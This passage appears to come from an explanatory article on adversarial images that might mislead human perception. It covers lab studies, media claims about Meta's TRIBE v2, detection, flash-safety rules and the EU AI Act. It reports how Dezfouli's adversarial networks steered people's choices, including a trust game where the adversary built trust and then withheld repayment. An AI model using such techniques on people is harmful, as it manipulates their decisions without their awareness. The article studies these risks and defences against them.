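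Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, built a program that comes close to the first step. It shows an observer an original picture and an altered version for 200 milliseconds each, then repeats one of them, and the observer says which it was. The program uses the answers to set how strongly it alters the next image, which it generates during the session. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplies only the directions of change, and the observer's answers are used to measure how far the program can go in each direction before the change becomes noticeable.

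The study measured when people notice a difference, not when they mistake one object for another, but the program could use answers from a naming task instead. A harder problem is that the experiment explored only 18 directions, all taken from the network, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can change in 150,528. A weakness particular to one person could easily lie outside those 18, so failing to find one there would be weak evidence that people don't have them. A single picture that repeatedly fooled one person and nobody else would show that they exist.

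## What an attack outside the laboratory would need, and what stands in its way

Public interest in images that might mislead people began with the 2018 experiment by Elsayed's team. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018) presented the altered cat photo as one of the first to fool both people and computer vision. The headline greatly overstated the evidence, because the perturbations had caused only a few more errors per hundred images shown for 63 milliseconds. The article described a risk to self-driving cars, which have to recognise every stop sign, but didn't warn of any danger to people. It also suggested that finding human weaknesses could improve AI.

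### Who fears what, and on what evidence

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the 2018 experiment and the larger 2023 study, called targeted manipulation of people one of his largest fears about AI in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He said he sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours, although its algorithm only rearranges existing posts. He thought he wouldn't stand a chance against a system that could generate video, sound and text live, aimed at his own brain and based on his online history.

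His evidence was the bias of 2 to 3 percentage points that his team had measured with its smallest perturbations. He also showed the audience two altered pictures and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the picture altered towards "cat", a split of roughly 60 to 40. This effect is much stronger than the one his team measured, but it came from one pair of pictures and a show of hands.

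The measured bias supports one part of his argument, that a perturbation computed on networks can push people in the same direction. It provides little evidence about personalised video, because the perturbations used no information about the viewer and nobody in the experiment had anything at stake. Veerabadran and colleagues were more cautious in print. They suggested that an attack might make a photo of a politician look more cat-like, and left open whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy. They did not test any practical use.

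After Meta released the brain model TRIBE v2 in March 2026, El Español's *Zuckerberg sabe lo que piensas* ("Zuckerberg knows what you think", 2026) warned of large-scale manipulation and called the model possibly the greatest danger yet to mental privacy. It based this mainly on Meta's record, including a court defeat over Instagram's addictive features and reports that reviewers had watched intimate videos from users' smart glasses. It offered no test in which the model had changed what anyone saw or did. The title is also wrong. As The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* explains, TRIBE v2 predicts an average brain response to what people see and hear, so it can't find out what a particular viewer is thinking.

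Others worried about what people might build later. Ta Nea's *Meta* (2026) reported that Meta released the model's weights and code under a licence that forbids commercial use. It also reported experts' caution that such models still explain a limited share of the variation in brain scans. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* argues that the open release keeps the technology from belonging to three or four laboratories, but also spreads whatever decoding abilities later researchers add. The specialists' main dispute is whether a model that predicts the brain also helps to explain it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes two neuroscientists who disagree on this question, and teams spending tens of millions of dollars on models of this kind.

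The results of the YouTube replay test are discouraging for a would-be manipulator. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* reports an average correlation of 0.06 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.15) between predicted brain response and replays across 48 popular videos, after correcting for people's tendency to replay beginnings. Loudness alone did about as well, at 0.04. Narrowing the measure to particular brain networks or to areas linked with reward didn't help.

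A model trained to predict replays from predicted responses across the whole cortex did no better than a control that used no brain predictions. Both reached a correlation of 0.47, the control by predicting the average replay curve of the other videos. With a stricter correction, the trained model's predictions matched the right video no better than an unrelated one. The study's explanation is that fitting a model to many people's scans averages away the variation that behaviour depends on. The sample is too small to exclude a weak relationship, and replaying a video is very different from being deceived by it.

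### What the experimenters controlled

Outside the laboratory, an attack would have to work on people who look wherever they like, view the image on their own screens, and are not given a list of answers to choose from.

| Condition | What the experimenters arranged | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Pictures at the centre of the screen in the naming tests | A small bias survived when people looked freely at two pictures |
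| Viewing time | 63 to 200 milliseconds in the main naming tests | Gaziv's effect held at 800 milliseconds; nobody has reported it for unlimited viewing |
| Screen and distance | One fast monitor, 61 cm away, for Elsayed's participants | Gaziv's and Veerabadran's participants used their own computers, but neither study compared distances |
| Answers | Two to nine labels, or two pictures to choose between | Free descriptions of Gaziv's images appear to be untested |
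| Image file | The experimenters controlled the file | The loss from recompressing or resizing appears to be unmeasured in people |
| Medium | A screen | Printed pictures and solid objects appear to be untested |

Viewing time is the best-studied of these conditions. A longer look seemed to help people much more in the 2018 experiment than in Gaziv's. Veerabadran and colleagues consider extended viewing essential for any practical consequence, because that is how people normally see.

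The effect of eye movements on an attack is less well understood. A person who studies a picture for five seconds typically moves their eyes 15 to 20 times, so each part of the perturbation is seen both sharply and blurrily. Veerabadran's participants were free to move their eyes and still showed a bias, but they were comparing two versions of a picture, not naming what a single picture showed. The monkey experiments that imitated natural viewing kept the animals' eyes still and needed a new perturbation for every image.

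Viewers see less fine detail from farther away. Suppose an image is 256 pixels across and 15 cm wide. At 61 cm it covers about 14 degrees of the visual field, or 18 pixels per degree, and a viewer can make out even its finest pattern if the contrast is high enough. At four times the distance it covers 3.5 degrees, or 73 pixels per degree. Its finest pattern then repeats about 36 times per degree, which is too fine for people with normal sight, who can resolve only about 30. A phone's small screen is less of an obstacle, because a picture 6 cm wide held at 30 cm covers 11 degrees, nearly as much as the image on the laboratory monitor.

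Compression also removes mostly fine detail. If a perturbation changes every brightness value by 2 levels, its total size in a JPEG block of 64 pixels is $2\sqrt{64} = 16$. If the perturbation resembles random noise, it spreads across the block's 64 wave patterns at about 2 each. At a common quality setting, the encoder rounds the coarse patterns in steps as small as 5 and the finest in steps of about 60, so most of the fine noise disappears. Broad changes, such as the contours that adversarially trained networks add, would lose less. This calculation covers only the image file, so an experiment would still have to measure the effect on viewers.

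Printing changes the image further, because a printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show and the light in the room alters the colours again. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and Firestone's rendered objects, but people saw only pictures of them on a screen.

The list of answers participants choose from may matter more than any of the optics, given how much Dujmović and colleagues changed their results by altering it. Outside the laboratory there is usually no list, and people learn what they are looking at from a caption, a voice or the rest of the scene. An attacker who could also write the caption might mislead people more with it than with changes to the pixels.

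### An attack on choices that worked from beginning to end

No study of vision has yet recorded people's responses, fitted a model to them, and used it to make strangers misperceive an ordinary photograph. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, completed the equivalent loop for simple choices. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small recurrent network, one that carries a memory from trial to trial, to predict each person's next action. If $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to the action person $n$ really took on trial $t$, the fitting minimised

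$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_n \sum_t \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters. They then froze this "learner model" and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary received a reward whenever the learner model did what the adversary wanted. In the first task its training ran for 100,000 to 900,000 steps, far more than anyone could run on people. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on new participants recruited online.

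In the first task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would earn a reward, with the goal of making people prefer one square chosen in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so neither was better overall. The learner model was built from earlier choices by 484 people.

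The 157 new participants chose the target square on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary placed the target's rewards on trials when the person was likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards on trials when the person was likely to miss them. If someone drifted away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

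The second task tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, which appeared on 90% of the 350 trials, and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It trained against a model of 770 people and received no information about the person playing. The 139 new participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

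The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units and could send any part of them to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers first recorded 232 people playing with a partner who returned random shares, then trained two adversaries to take the partner's place. The first was trained to earn as much as possible. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random partner by returning large shares early, cutting them once people trusted it, and returning nothing in the last round. The second was trained to make both players' earnings equal. When it played with 155 people, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with either the random partner or the first adversary.

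CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him calling the work theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The most relevant lesson for vision is that a model fitted to ordinary behaviour can guide an attack on people whose data were not used to fit it. The learner model predicted that people would choose the target square 76.4% of the time. They actually chose it 70% of the time, so about three quarters of the predicted shift above 50% carried over.

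The result also depended on having the right model. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time. The same adversary steered the model of human players to the target only 58% of the time. A network that performs the same task as people can therefore be a poor predictor of how they respond, as ordinary image classifiers had been.

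Attacking with images is a much larger problem, though. In the first task, the adversary had just four options on each trial, because each of the two squares either gave a reward or didn't. The learner models had at most ten memory cells, and data from a few hundred people were enough to fit them. A colour photograph has 150,528 values to choose. The first adversary could also respond to each choice a person made, whereas a published image is the same for everyone. The shape-ordering adversary, which also got no feedback, added only about two errors in 350 trials, but the tasks differ too much to attribute its smaller effect entirely to the lack of feedback.

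Participants saw the faces, shapes and repayments correctly, and responded to them much as they normally would. The adversary misled them by controlling which rewards they experienced. This is closer to what an online platform can do than to altering a picture of a dog so that people see a frog.

### Detecting an altered picture, or looking again

Someone who has the original photograph can find a perturbation by subtracting the original from the altered version. Without the original, a defender can blur or recompress the picture, which would remove much of the noise that fools ordinary networks. This would be less effective against the images that affect people most, because their changes take the form of beaks, ears and outlines, and a filter treats added outlines the same way as real ones. An attacker who knew about the filter could also design perturbations to survive it, much as Veerabadran's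 search favoured perturbations that survived rotation and resizing.

Automatic detection is also difficult because false alarms can far outnumber correct warnings when altered pictures are rare. Suppose a website receives a billion pictures, a thousand of them altered to mislead people, and its detector catches 99% of the altered pictures but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 990 altered pictures and about 10 million harmless ones, so only about one warning in 10,000 would be correct.

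A second look helps against weak effects, as the 2018 results suggest. So might a second display at another size or distance, if the misleading part is fine detail. Asking several people is a different matter. If a picture misleads each viewer independently with probability $p$, the probability that it misleads at least two out of three is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

In the work of Yuan's team, 24% of people took the human faces for monkeys. A majority vote among three people would lower that rate to about 15%, but it would raise the rate for Gaziv's targeted images from 60% to 65%. When most people make the same mistake, a second photograph of the scene or a signed record of what the camera captured is a better check.

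Limits on access to people's data would protect mainly against personalised attacks. Wei's team needed about 500 answers from each person to gain a small advantage with ambiguous digits, but Gaziv's images required no human responses. In 2024, Colorado and California both added neural data, such as brain recordings, to their lists of sensitive personal information. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it would not cover a record of choices like those in Dezfouli's study, although general privacy law may still do so.

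The same kind of record can help a defender. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four memory units to people's behaviour in two of Dezfouli's tasks, the squares and the shapes. From each network they calculated where a person's preference would settle if a particular choice repeatedly went unrewarded. Under the adversary, this value rose from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, equivalent to a rise in probability from 44% to 75%. They propose calculating it for each user of an online service and treating unusual drift as a sign that somebody is using rewards to steer that user.

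They could also partly predict who was susceptible before the manipulation began, with a correlation of −0.60 between the starting value and the later effect. That would be as useful for choosing victims as for protecting people. The audit requires detailed logs of individual behaviour, so strictly limiting their collection would weaken both the attack and this defence. The audit also checks for manipulation through rewards and would not detect an altered picture.

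### Flashing images and the European ban

Broadcasters already screen video for one kind of harmful image, flashing that can trigger seizures. In December 1997, a *Pokémon* episode with rapidly alternating red and blue frames sent nearly 700 people in Japan to hospital, many with seizures. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for web accessibility, set a limit of three flashes in any one second unless the flashes are small or faint enough. A general flash counts if brightness changes by at least 10% of the maximum and back again, and the darker image is below 80% of the maximum. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, applies similar limits to television, and software can check a film automatically before it is shown.

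This works because a few measurable quantities, mainly the rate, brightness, colour and area of the flashes, predict most of the danger. Nobody has a comparable rule for pictures that cause misperception. The direction of a perturbation matters as much as its size, and a size limit strict enough to exclude Gaziv's images would also exclude much ordinary retouching. A seizure is obvious within minutes, but detecting a bias of two percentage points takes thousands of choices. Ofcom's code also forbids broadcasters from using techniques that influence viewers without their being fully aware of it, but that rule gives no measurement that software could check.

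Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

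The Act's introductory text mentions images and video that people cannot perceive, so a perturbation too faint to notice could count as a subliminal technique. The other conditions are harder to meet. Choosing one picture of an omelette over another does no harm, and a regulator would have trouble showing that a bias of two points had changed any particular person's decision. An effect on a group might be easier to show, since the ban also covers groups and a small bias can change the group's total. It is also unclear how the ban applies to a picture that somebody optimises with a network and then publishes as an ordinary file, because the Act regulates AI systems rather than images. The Act largely does not cover the laboratory work, since it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.
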